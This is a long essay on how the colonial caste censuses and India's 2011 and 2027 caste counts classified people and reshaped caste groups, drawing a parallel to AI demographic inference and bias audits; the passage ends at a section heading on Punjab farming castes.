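# Colonial Caste Censuses and AI Demographic Inference: How Measuring Groups Can Change Them

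## Caste, the colonial census and software that infers group membership

In the colonial caste censuses, British officials recorded the caste of most people in India. The censuses began in 1871–72, and the last full caste tables date from 1931. Many historians think the counts changed the castes they recorded, though others think the divisions were already old and firm. A related worry now applies to the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies and public bodies use to estimate people's race, gender, age and sometimes caste from faces, names or addresses. Auditors also use such estimates to check whether other systems treat groups differently.

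### Varna and jati

The English word "caste" covers two Indian ideas. Varna is the scheme of four ranked orders in Brahmanical texts: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers and servants). Some people fall outside the scheme, and higher castes treated many of them as untouchable. A jati is a local birth group whose members usually marry within the group. India has thousands of jatis, and their names and standing vary by region.

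A person's jati determined whom they could marry and often what work they did. Their varna was closer to a claim about the jati's rank in an all-India order, and neighbours could dispute it. The Kayasths of Bengal, a caste of writers and clerks, claimed to be Kshatriyas. Their rivals the Baidyas, by tradition physicians, replied that the High Court in Calcutta had declared the Kayasths Shudras. Herbert Risley, who ran the 1901 census, recounts the quarrel in *People of India*. He left it open in his own table for Bengal by listing the two castes alphabetically.

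Risley also wrote that no column on the census form produced "a more bewildering variety of entries" than caste, even though one might expect everyone to know their caste in a country where birth governed so much of life. Some people named a well-known caste. Others gave a religious sect, a subcaste, a title that sounded finer than the caste's name, an occupation, or the province they came from. After the census offices had sorted these answers, the 1901 tables still listed 2,378 main castes and tribes.

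E. A. H. Blunt, a former census superintendent, reported much the same in *The Caste System of Northern India* (1931). A man from a family of Telis, the oil-pressers of northern India, could sincerely describe himself in several ways. He might say he was a Vaishya, which is a varna, or a Teli. He might name the smaller subcaste within which his family married, or his section, a still smaller group whose members may not marry each other. He might also give a title that people of his caste used.

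Blunt's account suggests that the level of caste that mattered to people changed with the occasion. A father arranging a marriage had to know about subcastes and sections. A Brahmin deciding whether to accept water from a stranger, Blunt says, cared only about the man's broad class, not whether he was a Teli or a Nai (a barber). The census asked for one answer without specifying an occasion. This seems a fairer explanation than Blunt's own, which was that the complexity of Hindu society had left the average Hindu ignorant of the caste system.

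People also preferred some answers to others, and a truthful answer could be a way to claim status. Blunt noticed that a man was especially likely to name a varna when others doubted his caste's right to it, and to name his subcaste when it sounded better than his caste.

### The counts, from 1871 to the present

The government's most basic reason for a census was that it did not know how many people it ruled. Several provinces had held their own counts since the 1850s, but elsewhere officials relied on estimates. The *Memorandum on the Census of British India of 1871-72* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1875) reports that the estimate for Bengal, the most populous province, proved "utterly wrong". ThePrint's *How the 1881 census redefined colonial rule in India* (2026) describes how officials used population density figures for irrigation and famine relief, and quotes their view that only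 a "direct bearing on the actual government" of India could justify such a costly exercise.

That explains why officials counted people better than it explains why they recorded caste. They also wanted caste because they took it for a guide to how Indians lived and behaved. The 1875 memorandum, for instance, has a chapter on the proportions of the sexes within religious and caste divisions, followed by one on female infanticide, a crime the British associated with particular castes. Risley also had a scholarly motive, hoping that the 1901 figures would give a statistical basis to an ethnographic survey of India then under way.

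The first general census, in 1871–72, left out the Punjab, Oudh and Berar. These provinces had held counts a few years earlier, and the government wanted to save money and avoid disturbing people again so soon. Their totals came from returns three to six years older than the rest. Census of India's *Census Questions (1872-2011)* reproduces the 1872 house register, which had a column headed "Caste or Class".

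Each provincial report then grouped the replies as its writer thought best, and the memorandum called the result "not satisfactory". The North-Western Provinces report specified 291 Hindu castes, while the Punjab report named 19. Madras arranged its castes in 17 sets, mostly by occupation. Bombay used only the four varnas and put 86 per cent of the total under Shudra. Regional differences cannot explain so wide a spread. Much of it came from the category list, the set of groups into which a census can place people, and Bombay's four categories could record almost nothing about jati. A longer list would not have solved the problem either. The Bengal report estimated that the province had about a thousand separate tribes and castes, and many thousands counting subdivisions. An earlier census of the city of Benares alone had found 107 distinct Brahmin castes.

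India's ten-yearly censuses began in 1881 with the first to cover nearly all of the country on one date and under one commissioner. On the night of 17 February, enumerators went from door to door, each responsible for about sixty houses or 300 people. They filled in the forms themselves, since few householders could read. The count came to 253,891,821 people. ThePrint reports that many people distrusted the census, that rumours of a new tax and of conscription spread while Britain was at war in Afghanistan, and that some families hid their children and old people.

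Caste stayed on the form through the next five censuses, and in 1901 Risley also had his provincial superintendents rank castes by social standing. The 1931 census was the last to produce full caste tables. Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, said in a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1944) that enumerators in 1941 had collected information no less complete than before, but that the Government of India had limited the all-India tables because of the war. Some provincial caste figures were still published, including district counts of selected castes in *Census Of India 1941, Vol-IV, Bengal* (Dutch, 1942).

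Independent India then stopped counting most castes. From 1951 the census recorded only Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official lists of formerly untouchable castes and of tribal communities. In a reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, the home ministry confirmed that this was deliberate policy. Chandramouli (2026), in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census*, interprets the change as an attempt, at least ostensibly, to encourage a common citizenship. Chandramouli, who ran the 2011 census, also describes a drawback. India reserves public jobs and college places for Other Backward Classes (OBCs), an administrative category of disadvantaged castes outside the two Scheduled lists, but estimates of how many people belong to it still rely on figures from 1931. A separate survey in 2011 asked everyone's caste and collected several hundred thousand different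 entries, but the government never released the caste results.

India's cabinet committee on political affairs decided on 30 April 2025 to include caste in the next census, according to Press Information Bureau's *Census 2027* (2026). The government scheduled the count for September 2026 in snow-bound Himalayan districts and for 2027 in the rest of the country. The "first time" in the headline of The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) is accurate only for the period since independence. The same article reports that the form will probably have no list of castes and that enumerators will write down whatever people tell them. A Teli today would then face the same open question as the Teli Blunt described.

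### Demographic inference and bias audits

Demographic inference means estimating a person's race, gender, age, caste or similar attribute from other data, without asking them. For example, a website that sells wine might require each visitor to look into a phone camera. Software estimates the visitor's age from the image, and the site then either lets them in or requires an identity document. Other systems guess gender from a first name, or race from a surname and an address, as the American method called BISG does. Someone has to fix the list of categories in advance, as in a census, but no enumerator questions the person. The Teli could at least choose which of his names to give, whereas a person classified from a photograph has no such choice and may not know that a program has assigned them to a group.

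A bias audit tests whether a system's decisions or errors differ between demographic groups. Suppose an employer uses software to shortlist job applicants, and an auditor examines applications from 200 women and 200 men. The software has shortlisted 60 of the women (30 per cent) and 90 of the men (45 per cent). The gap needs an explanation, but it does not prove unfair treatment, since the applicants may differ in relevant ways. To calculate either rate, the auditor must know which applicants are women. If applicants gave their gender on the application form, the auditor can rely on self-identification, a person's own statement of group membership. If they did not, the auditor may use a program that guesses gender from first names, and the audit will then include that program's mistakes and use its gender categories.

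### Three claims about a category

People who object to a classification often make several complaints at once, which an invented example can help separate. In the example, some families in a port fish, some ferry passengers across the bay, and many do both. A government clerk arrives with a form that has three boxes: Fishers, Ferrymen and Others.

Suppose a census clerk records a woman who has fished all her life under "Ferrymen", and the form goes into a cellar where nobody looks at it again. The category is inaccurate, but the mistake has no effect. She goes on fishing, and her neighbours think of her as they did before.

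Now suppose that the government reads the forms and offers Fishers a cheaper licence. Families who used to do both kinds of work begin to call themselves Fishers. They sell their ferries, and after some years they no longer marry into families that kept theirs. When the clerk comes back, there are more Fishers than before and hardly anyone who is difficult to place. This is feedback, in which a classification changes people's identity, behaviour or treatment, and that change alters what the next measurement finds. The identity has also hardened, meaning that a loose, overlapping description has become exclusive and stable, and more depends on it. The form now fits the town better because people have changed to match its categories. A close fit between a category and the people in it is therefore no evidence that the category did not change them.

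The census category Others includes potters, salt-makers and a few migrant carpenters, who have never thought of themselves as having anything in common. When the government gives seats on the harbour board to Fishers and Ferrymen but not to Others, the potters, salt-makers and carpenters hire a hall to protest. They form an association and choose a better name, and twenty years later their children introduce themselves by it. The port had people who fished, and knew they did, before the census clerk came, but the category Others created a community that nobody had belonged to before.

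These claims need different evidence. A researcher can show that a category is inaccurate by comparing the record with what people say about themselves. Showing that the category changed those people requires some idea of what would have happened without it, perhaps from a similar port that no clerk visited. Showing that the category created a group also requires records that predate the first count and don't mention the group.

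Writing about the Indian census does not always distinguish creating groups from changing them. ThePrint quotes the demographer R. B. Bhagat, who holds that the census has taken part in "creating communities or fundamentally altering the traits of existing communities". The first claim is much stronger, and evidence that the census altered existing communities does not show that it created new ones. Chandramouli writes that enumeration hardened boundaries and encouraged competition for status. This is a claim about change, and it would hold even if every caste in the tables were centuries old.

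The question is under what conditions sorting people into groups changes the groups. For India, this depends on which of the three claims the evidence supports, and by what steps an entry on a form could have affected anyone's life. For AI, it depends on whether systems that infer race, gender, age or caste, and the audits that rely on their labels, meet the same conditions when nobody has asked the people concerned and most of them will never see the label.

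## How a spoken answer became a caste in a table

Suppose that in 1901 an enumerator asked Blunt's Teli for his caste, and he gave the name of his subcaste, Kanaujia. The name means only that his people trace their origins to the old city of Kannauj. Brahmins and washermen also had Kanaujia subdivisions, so the answer alone could have put him in the table with the Brahmins, the washermen or his own caste, the oil-pressers. Where he was counted depended on the form, the enumerator, and clerks and officials he would never meet.

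### From the doorstep to the census office

The 1891 schedule had one column for a person's caste or race and another for its subdivision, so a careful enumerator would have written "Teli" in the first and "Kanaujia" in the second. The 1901 schedule had a single column, for the caste of Hindus and Jains and the tribe or race of everyone else, so an enumerator could now write "Kanaujia" without "Teli". The new heading also implied that Muslims did not have castes, though many Muslim weavers, barbers and oil-pressers belonged to hereditary groups much like those of their Hindu neighbours.

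Most enumerators were village accountants, schoolmasters and other local men who could write. They usually questioned the head of the household, who answered for everybody in it. An enumerator from the same village would know that the man was a Teli and could write that down whatever he said. In a town, an enumerator who didn't know the man had to accept his answer or argue with it. Instructions warned against vague entries, but the enumerator had to recognize them. Supervisors went through the books before the final check on census night and could correct whatever looked wrong to them.

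Risley wrote in *People of India* that the answers then "undergo a series of transformations". Enumerators, many of whom Risley thought barely literate, wrote them down in the local language. Clerks in the provincial census offices then turned the entries into English spelling. Indian scripts and English letters do not correspond neatly, so two clerks could spell the same name differently or give different names the same spelling. From 1901, the clerks copied each person's details onto a slip of paper, coloured by religion, and sorted the slips into pigeonholes. When nobody in the office recognised a name, they wrote to local officials to ask about it.

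### Merging the names

To decide where a slip belonged, the offices used indexes of caste names, which drew on earlier counts and showed which names were synonyms or subcastes of others. This step is coding, the conversion of a recorded answer into one of a fixed set of categories. A clerk who read "Teli" had nothing to decide, but one who read "Kanaujia" might check the occupation column. If the man pressed oil, the slip could go with the Telis. If he had given up pressing oil and opened a shop, the clerk had to guess from the district, ask a superior, or leave him among those whose caste the office could not determine.

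Superintendents faced the harder question of how different two groups had to be to count as separate castes. Denzil Ibbetson, who ran the 1881 census in the Punjab, found clans that were Rajput in one district and Jat in another. Rajputs were landowners with a warrior tradition, and Jats were farmers. He thought the two differed more in social standing than in descent, and that a Jat family could rise to Rajput status, for instance by no longer letting its widows remarry. An official could follow the local labels and split such a clan between two castes, or follow descent and overrule what people called themselves, and no instruction could make either choice correct.

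Some people had no caste name that the office could use. Middleton, a superintendent of the 1921 census in the same province, admitted that when officials could not find a true caste for people, they had "labelled them with the name of an hereditary occupation". An outsider could hardly have discovered this coding rule from the printed table.

The number of castes in the tables therefore depended on how readily officials merged names. The tables had 2,378 main castes and tribes in 1901, while The Wire gives 4,147 castes for 1931. Some groups may have split in those thirty years, but splits are unlikely to account for an increase of three quarters. It is more likely that officials changed what they were willing to treat as a separate caste. Tables for the whole of India also tended to leave out small castes or combine them in a remainder. The Telis were numerous enough to be listed, but a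 caste of a few hundred families could be missing from the tables even if its members had answered the question accurately.

### The order of the table

Once the clerks had a list of castes, officials had to choose how to order it. They wanted an order that explained what caste was, although an alphabetical list would have let them avoid taking a position on that.

Several early provincial reports classified castes by varna, as Bombay's did with its four categories. Officials had to decide which varna a caste belonged to, even though castes disputed this. Blunt's Teli might call himself a Vaishya, while his Brahmin neighbours would probably have called him a Shudra. W. R. Cornish, who wrote the Madras report on the 1871 census, doubted that Hindus had ever been divided into four classes, and thought their sacred writings were no guide to how castes began.

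In the caste chapter of his Punjab report, which the provincial government reprinted as *Panjab Castes* (1916), Ibbetson argued that caste was more a social institution than a religious one and that occupation was its main basis. But he did not arrange his material by occupation alone. He had one section for the Baloch, the Pathans and related peoples of the frontier, another for Jats and Rajputs, and others for priests, traders, artisans and menials. He classified Pathans by descent, whatever they did for a living, and potters by trade.

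John Nesfield, an education official in the North-Western Provinces and Oudh, applied the idea more strictly. In his *Brief View of the Caste System* (1885), he held that "function, and function only" had produced the castes, and he ranked them by how early in human progress he believed their work had appeared. Hunting and fishing castes stood near the bottom. Crafts he thought older than metalworking ranked below those that had grown up with it, and traders and priests ranked higher still. Nesfield had no records of the stages he supposed the castes had passed through, so his evidence for this history was largely the ranking itself.

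J. A. Baines, the commissioner of the 1891 census, arranged the tables for the whole country by occupation, grouping castes into broad classes such as agricultural and pastoral, professional, commercial, and artisan. He used each caste's traditional occupation, so a Brahmin who farmed or cooked for a living was still listed with the priests, and a Teli who had opened a shop was still listed as an oil-presser. People's actual occupations appeared in a different table. Risley complained that the result was "a patchwork classification in which occupation predominates", because Baines had also considered race, history and geography.

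Risley's own scheme, in 1901, classified castes by "social precedence", meaning the rank that Indian public opinion gave each caste at the time. His provincial superintendents consulted local people and looked for signs of rank in everyday conduct, including whether Brahmins would take water from a caste's members, whether respectable Brahmins would serve the caste as priests, and what its members ate. These were real customs, and a scheme built on them came closer than Nesfield's to the distinctions that Indians themselves drew. But opinion varied by district and by who was asked. A superintendent who consulted educated men of high caste would learn how those men ranked the Telis, and the Telis could well have ranked themselves higher.

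Risley also believed that rank followed race, and that he could measure this. His nasal index was the width of the nose as a percentage of its height:

nasal index = 100 × width ÷ height

In the 1880s Risley organised measurements of nearly 6,000 people from 89 castes and tribes of northern India and worked out an average nasal index for each group. The index is the width of the nose as a percentage of its height, so a nose 35 millimetres wide and 50 millimetres high has an index of 70. Risley treated figures below 70 as fine, those from 70 to 85 as medium and higher ones as broad. He claimed that if one arranged the castes from the finest average nose to the broadest, "this order substantially corresponds with the accepted order of social precedence". He took this as evidence that caste had grown out of contact between a conquering race and a conquered one.

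The enumerators of 1901 did not measure noses, and no one's entry in the tables depended on such measurements. The measurements mattered because they made a ranking based on opinion look like a fact of nature. Even on Risley's terms they were weak evidence, since two groups can have different averages and still overlap a great deal. The sociologist G. S. Ghurye went back over the figures in *Caste and Race in India* (1932) and found that physical type followed rank in the region around the upper Ganges but not in the other regions he examined. If caste rank had been a record of racial descent, the pattern should have appeared in those regions too. Nesfield had already rejected the racial theory on simpler grounds, writing that a visitor to the Sanskrit College at Benares could not have told its high-caste students from the men who swept the road outside.

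Castes that thought the 1901 census ranked them too low sent petitions, and E. A. Gait, who ran the 1911 census, did not repeat the ranking. Over his lifetime, the Teli could therefore have appeared in a table of occupations, a table of ranks and a table without ranks, without changing anything about how he lived.

### A unit that officials could not define

Some of the officials closest to the work doubted that it could succeed. W. C. Plowden, who reported on the 1872 count in the North-Western Provinces, found caste so confusing that he hoped nobody would try to record it again. He then ran the 1881 census of India, which recorded caste. Ibbetson opened his discussion of caste in the Punjab by saying he felt like an old agnostic whose philosophy was "The only thing I know is that I know nothing". He explained that almost any statement that was true of a caste in one part of the province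 would be false of the same people somewhere else.

Risley defined a caste as a collection of families with a common name who claimed a common ancestor, professed the same hereditary calling, and were regarded by informed people as one community. He added that members almost always married within their caste, and that a caste usually contained smaller circles within which they also had to marry. The Telis are one caste under this definition because they share a name and a calling. But if castes are defined by marriage, each Teli subcaste is a caste, and "Teli" is a name for several castes. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they give very different totals.

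The historian Padmanabh Samarendra, in *Census in Colonial India and the Birth of Caste* (2011), argues that officials never managed to define caste in a way that let them count it. A census table needs units that are the same kind of thing everywhere and do not overlap, so that each person belongs to exactly one. The officials assumed that castes were such units, and for sixty years they looked for the trait that would identify them. They tried varna, occupation, marriage and race, but each failed somewhere. In Samarendra's view, they failed because no such units existed. Jatis had no uniform boundaries across the country, and officials had merged them with varna into an all-India system of separate, countable castes.

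This account persuasively explains why the category lists kept changing. The tables had to work for a whole province or the whole country, so the account holds even if, as a critic could argue, many useful categories lack a sharp definition and villagers who arranged marriages knew well enough where a jati ended. On this evidence, better enumerators could not have fixed the tables' inaccuracy. Samarendra also concludes that caste in its modern sense originated in the census. That conclusion needs evidence about how people lived before 1871, as well as evidence about how officials failed to classify them.

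### The 4,673,034 names of 2011

The Socio-Economic and Caste Census (SECC) asked everyone's caste in 2011. Business Standard's *States/UTs asked to rectify more than 1.45 crore errors* gives the government's account of how it arranged the work. State governments did the fieldwork, with technical help from the Registrar General, the head of the census organisation. The cabinet had decided that a group of experts would classify the castes only after the fieldwork was over. Officials had not prepared a register of castes beforehand, and enumerators wrote the names in an open field.

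When the government reviewed the returns in July 2015, it found 4,673,034 distinct caste names. They included subcastes, synonyms, surnames, clan names and different spellings of the same word, much of which would have been familiar to Risley.

The 2011 figure counts the names enumerators wrote down before anyone had finished merging them, whereas the 4,147 castes of 1931 are what remained after clerks had merged the names. Newspapers often set the two figures side by side, which makes it look as though India had gained more than four and a half million castes or the enumerators of 2011 were incompetent. A count of every spelling that reached the census offices in 1931 would also have been far higher than 4,147, though nobody can now say by how much.

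The government later described the problem in more detail to the Supreme Court, after the state of Maharashtra sued to obtain the data. Prokerala's *SECC 2011 caste data unreliable, several entries had numbers, symbols* (2026) summarises the government's affidavit of September 2021. The census had recorded 428,677 castes among Maharashtra's population of about 103 million, while the official lists of Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and OBCs for the state had only 494 entries between them. Those lists leave out castes that qualify for no special status, but that cannot account for such a large gap. More than 99 per cent of the recorded castes had fewer than 100 members. Most of these were probably misspellings, surnames or clan names, though a few may have been small communities that no list had ever included.

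In Kerala, enumerators had spelt the name of the Mappilas, a Muslim community of the Malabar coast, in 40 ways, and each spelling became a separate caste in the data. Anyone who knew the region could correct that. Pawar and Powar were harder to sort out because the names sound alike, which is a reason to merge them, but only Powar was on the OBC list. Merging them could count Pawars as OBCs, while keeping them apart would leave out any Powar whose name had been misspelt as Pawar. Either decision could change the size of a category on which the state bases reserved jobs and college places.

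Other entries contained no caste. In several hundred cases, enumerators wrote a number or a symbol. Some put "X" because a household refused to answer or they could not work out its caste. About 11 per cent of people in Maharashtra appeared under "No caste", and the affidavit does not show how many of them rejected caste and how many had a caste that the enumerator failed to record.

The central government also sent the states 81,958,314 errors in the caste returns to correct, roughly one for every sixteen of the SECC's nearly 1.3 billion records. By July 2015 the states had dealt with 67,381,119, or about 82 per cent, according to Business Standard. That left 14,577,195, nearly half of them in Maharashtra. Correcting an error did not classify the caste, however, because someone would still need to decide what a correctly spelt "Kanaujia" meant.

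The government released the social and economic results for rural areas in July 2015 and announced that the economist Arvind Panagariya would lead an expert group to classify the castes. The following month, a home ministry reply in Lok Sabha's *OBC Population* (2015) stated that the caste data were "not yet finalized", and the government never published them. By 2021 the government held that they were unfit for any official use. The Wire's *Govt departments differed over use of OBC list for caste enumeration* quotes the Supreme Court's remark that December that, on the government's own evidence, the data were "unusable for any purpose whatsoever". The court dismissed Maharashtra's petition, relying on the government's description without examining the returns, so outsiders still cannot judge how much of the 2011 data careful coding might have saved.

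### An open field again in 2027

The government told the court in the same affidavit that a drop-down menu of castes would have been ideal, but it has chosen an open field again for most people in the 2027 census. Officials tested the format in 16 states and territories from 6 to 20 July 2026, The Wire reported. The Registrar General published the final list of 40 questions on 14 August.

Question 10 deals with caste. Members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes choose from the official list for their state. Everyone else gives a caste name, which the enumerator enters as stated. According to Vidrohi's *Why India Needs a Scientific, Transparent and Credible Caste Census*, people may also choose "No Caste" or "Does not want to declare Caste". These two options separate people who say they have no caste from people who would rather not name it, groups that the 2011 returns mixed together.

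The question does not ask whether someone is an OBC. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, points out that the central and state governments keep separate lists of the castes that count as OBC. A respondent may know her caste but not which lists include it. Somebody will therefore have to match the caste names to the lists after the count to produce an OBC total.

NDTV's *Census Asks 40 Questions. Why Number 10 Is A Battleground* explains how the Mandal Commission, which recommended reserved government jobs for OBCs in 1980, estimated their numbers without a count. It started with the whole population and subtracted non-Hindus (16.16 per cent), Scheduled Castes and Tribes (22.56 per cent) and "forward" Hindu castes (17.58 per cent). This left 43.7 per cent as backward Hindu castes. The commission then assumed that about the same proportion of non-Hindus were backward,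 which added roughly eight percentage points and brought the total to 52 per cent. It took the figure for forward castes from 1931 because there was nothing newer. A clerk's decision in 1931 about a family's caste could therefore still affect an estimate that politicians quote today.

Officials defend the open field by saying that people should state their own caste rather than have the state determine it. An unnamed home ministry official told the Indian Express, in a report relayed by The Wire, that a census is "not a verification exercise, only a recording exercise". If a Brahmin claims to be a Yadav, a member of a large northern caste that counts as OBC, the enumerator will not ask for a certificate. The Registrar General, Mrityunjay Kumar Narayan, also says that nobody can use an individual's census record to claim a benefit. Rediff's *No proof, no benefits* (2026) quotes him saying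 that the government will publish only aggregate statistics.

This is a good argument against letting an enumerator overrule a respondent, but officials would still need to code the answers. If they published every answer exactly as given, they would have another list of millions of names. If they merged two names, they would be deciding that two groups of people belong to one caste, after the interview, when those people could no longer object to the enumerator.

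The Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the ruling party grew, had a different objection to set lists. According to The Wire, the RSS and some allied groups feared that using the existing central and state lists could further entrench classifications that they associate with British rule. The fear has some basis in history, as Chandramouli notes that the commissions that set out to identify the backward classes after independence relied on the 1931 census. But the objection applies at least as well to the Scheduled Castes. The British government issued their first official list in 1936, and the 2027 census keeps a set list for them. The constitution gives those lists a legal role that the census cannot ignore. Anyone who strictly opposes inherited categories would still have to explain why a Dalit, a member of one of the formerly untouchable castes,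 must choose from a list while a Brahmin may write anything.

Two states have shown that a list of castes can at least produce a table. Bihar's survey, published in 2023, had codes for 214 castes and a 215th for everyone else. Telangana's list in 2024 had 242 castes, plus "Others" and "No Caste". NDTV reports that enumerators in both states matched each spoken answer to the list on the spot. Coding answers at the doorstep instead of in a distant office at least gives respondents a chance to correct mistakes.

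Giving each caste a code does not settle which groups count as separate castes. Jitan Ram Manjhi, a former chief minister of Bihar, complained in the state assembly that the survey had given separate codes to the Bhuiyan and the Musahar, which he considered a single community. Under one code, he said, they would have numbered 5.4 million, and a larger community has a stronger claim on welfare spending. The disagreement did not come from a spelling error, and Manjhi would have had the same complaint even if every respondent had answered truthfully and every enumerator had picked the right code.

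Neither the social justice ministry nor the census office seemed eager to take responsibility for a national caste list. Unnamed officials told the Indian Express, in a report cited by The Wire, that the ministry offered the census office the central OBC list, which has 2,483 entries, at a meeting on 1 June 2026. In its first note of the meeting, the census office instead emphasised that the ministry had no comprehensive list of castes and no constitutional duty to keep one. A ministry official called the wording a "trap" because it appeared to make the ministry responsible for the missing list. The ministry sent back a corrected note, which the census office accepted at the end of June.

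### Whether software can sort the answers

J. K. Bajaj rejects the hope that artificial intelligence could do what the clerks with their pigeonholes did, only faster. He served on the Rohini Commission, the government commission on dividing the OBCs into subcategories, and so has worked with caste lists at length. He gave three kinds of example in an interview with Nair (2026), *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*. An enumerator may hear Balija, a southern caste name, as "Balaja" and so create a second caste. Kapu and Telaga may be two names for one caste, although there are also different groups called Kapu. And a name such as Bhandari or Modi can belong to unrelated communities in different regions.

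Bajaj goes too far in concluding that no AI model can correct errors of this kind, because AI "is not a social scientist". Software can recognise "Balaja" as a likely misspelling of "Balija", particularly if it also has the district and the language of the answer. Location could also help with Bhandari and Modi in places where only one community uses the name. Where several do, the software would need another fact about the person, as the clerk did with "Kanaujia".

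Kapu and Telaga present a different difficulty. Even if a program were trained on everything written about the two names, people might still disagree about whether they refer to one caste. Its developers would then have no agreed answers against which to measure its accuracy. They could make it merge the names or keep them apart, but the decision would be theirs or the government's. The same problem would arise with Bhuiyan and Musahar, and with Ibbetson's Jats and Rajputs.

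Bajaj also argues that census officials cannot legally combine separate entries once enumerators have recorded them. If he is right, officials could not use even a flawless program's results to merge castes. He proposes matching each answer to cleaned central and state lists during the interview instead.

Officials have said much more about recording the answers than about coding them. The Indian Express's sources say enumerators will not sort surnames or subcastes into broader castes. Vidrohi, who leads a campaign group for the backward classes, writes that the government has promised a "Code Directory" for several of the descriptive questions, including the one on Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Bajaj mentions claims that the system will hold caste lists for each state and district in the background, though he doubts the lists will help if enumerators must enter exactly what they hear. The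 Press Information Bureau's official description of the census covers mobile apps, encryption and a website where people can answer for themselves in 16 languages, but gives no rule for merging caste names. None of these statements shows that officials have decided to code the answers with AI.

Chandramouli concludes from the SECC that officials must settle and test the coding rules before enumeration begins, including how to transliterate names between scripts and what to do with ambiguous entries. It is already too late to start this work for the snow-bound areas of Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh, where enumeration had finished by early October 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Most other Indians will answer Question 10 in February 2027.

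## How people responded to being counted by caste

Few of the people counted in the census ever saw its tables, but the classification reached them when others used it. Newspapers printed the 1901 caste rankings, land officials and legislators drew up lists of castes with special rights, and the police kept registers of communities they regarded as criminal.

Two different responses to being counted by caste can look the same in census records. A family may give an enumerator a new caste name but otherwise live as it did before, so that only its reporting has changed. Or it may also give up an occupation, marry into different families and bring up its children under the new name, so that its identity has changed. In both cases, the census table shows one caste growing and another shrinking. To tell the two apart, a historian needs evidence from outside the census, such as whom people married.

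### Petitions for a higher rank or a new name

In the spring of 1901 the Khatris, a largely commercial caste of the Punjab and northern India, learned that census officials meant to rank them as Vaishyas. They considered themselves Kshatriyas, one order higher. Khatris held protest meetings, one of which recorded its "deep sense of alarm and indignation". They quoted British ethnography to support their claim, and a Benares newspaper asked whether Risley knew what several English writers had said about them. Risley gave way in a letter that a Lahore newspaper printed in October. He agreed to move them up, praised their research, and said he hoped to use it in revising the entry on Khatris in his own handbook of castes.

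*Colonial Perceptions of Indian Society and the Emergence of Caste(s) Associations* (1978), which documents the exchange, argues that the caste organisations of the period were largely responses to foreigners' attempts to define Indian society. The Khatri case supports the narrower point that protesters got officials to record a rank they already claimed. Nothing in the episode suggests that Khatris began to live differently.

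Most petitioners did less well. Officials hardly ever accepted a claim in full, and by 1931 they usually compromised by printing a caste's old name with the new one in brackets, or the reverse. But petitions kept coming. To find out which castes sent them, the political scientist Lee (2015), in *The Origins of Identity Politics*, went through the provincial census reports from 1901 to 1931 and noted each caste whose request for a new name had reached the authorities. The sample covers castes that made up more than 0.5 per cent of a province's Hindus in 1901. Each caste appears once per province per census, giving 1,130 observations, of which 262 have a petition. The share with a petition rose from 17 per cent in 1901 to 33 per cent in 1931.

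Lee expected few petitions from either the least or the most educated castes. A caste with almost no literate members had nobody to draft a petition or print a caste history. The Madigas, leatherworkers of the Andhra coast, numbered 808,000 in 1911 but had only 24 lawyers, doctors and teachers, and they sent no petition. The Kayasths of Bihar, among the most educated castes, made up 1.2 per cent of the province's population and held almost a third of its senior civil service posts. Their politicians could succeed without appealing to caste, and such appeals might have lost them votes from outside it. The raw figures fit Lee's expectation fairly well.

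| Male literacy in the caste | Observations | With a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 129 | 11% |
| 1–5% | 334 | 24% |
| 5–10% | 104 | 30% |
| 10–20% | 133 | 26% |
| 20–30% | 98 | 39% |
| 30–40% | 50 | 28% |
| Over 40% | 72 | 21% |

The remaining 210 observations have no literacy figure. Lee's main regression, which compares each caste with itself in other years and provinces, gives a similar curve. Its coefficients put the peak at about 36 per cent male literacy, a level few castes reached. The evidence that petitions became more common as literacy spread is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became rarer at the highest literacy levels, where the last row of the table is based on 15 petitions. The published version, *The Origins of Ethnic Activism* (2019), keeps the curve but frames the argument in terms of education, whereas the earlier paper used the broader terms of wealth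 and status.

Census officials blamed Risley's ranking for the petitions. J. H. Hutton, who ran the 1931 census, complained that every census since the ranking had brought a "pestiferous deluge" of them. The ranking probably taught caste leaders to use the census to make claims, as Lee accepts. But the petitions peaked thirty years after it, and castes were not significantly more likely to petition where officials arranged the table by rank or occupation than where they listed castes alphabetically. *Caste in the Census of India* (2020), a chapter of Lee's later book, describes some leaders who wanted to leave the ranking altogether rather than rise in it, and who asked for a new name because the old one suggested subordination. Printing caste names in an official document seems to have been enough to make them worth arguing over. The data cannot show what the same leaders would have done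 without a census, since officials had counted every caste in the sample.

A petition is also poor evidence of what ordinary members of a caste thought. In the United Provinces in 1931, registered caste associations, called sabhas, submitted 62.5 per cent of a sample of petitions, and large informal groups submitted another 33 per cent. Landlords and lawyers tended to run the sabhas. One sabha for the Bhumihars, a landowning caste, had ten officers, including four large landlords, two lawyers and a college president. Lee thinks most caste members probably never heard of the petitions sent on their behalf.

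Members were more likely to notice the other things sabhas did, such as giving scholarships, publishing journals, campaigning against expensive weddings and helping families find husbands and wives. Matchmaking meant deciding who belonged to the caste. The Nadars of the Tamil country show how far this work could go. Their neighbours knew them as Shanans, a low-ranking caste associated with tapping palms for toddy, an alcoholic drink, although most were tenant farmers. Their association, the Nadar Mahajana Sangam, repeatedly asked the census to replace "Shanan" with "Nadar" or "Kshatriya". It also urged members to stop tapping toddy and to wear the sacred thread of the higher varnas, and built a network of welfare services that included a bank. "Nadar" is now the caste's ordinary name. The census contributed only a little to this change of identity, because the petitions joined a campaign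 that was already under way. Shanan women had fought in the 1850s for the right to cover their upper bodies, and wealthy Nadars' demands to enter temples had led to riots in 1899, two years before Risley's ranking.

In northern India, associations often claimed to speak for several marriage groups. The Srivastavas, Saksenas, Bhatnagars and Mathurs, who did not marry one another, came together in 1887 in a conference of Kayasths. The conference did not approve marriages between them until 1909. For more than twenty years, they shared a political identity under a name that the census also used, while families continued to arrange marriages within the smaller groups.

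### Land for farming castes in the Punjab

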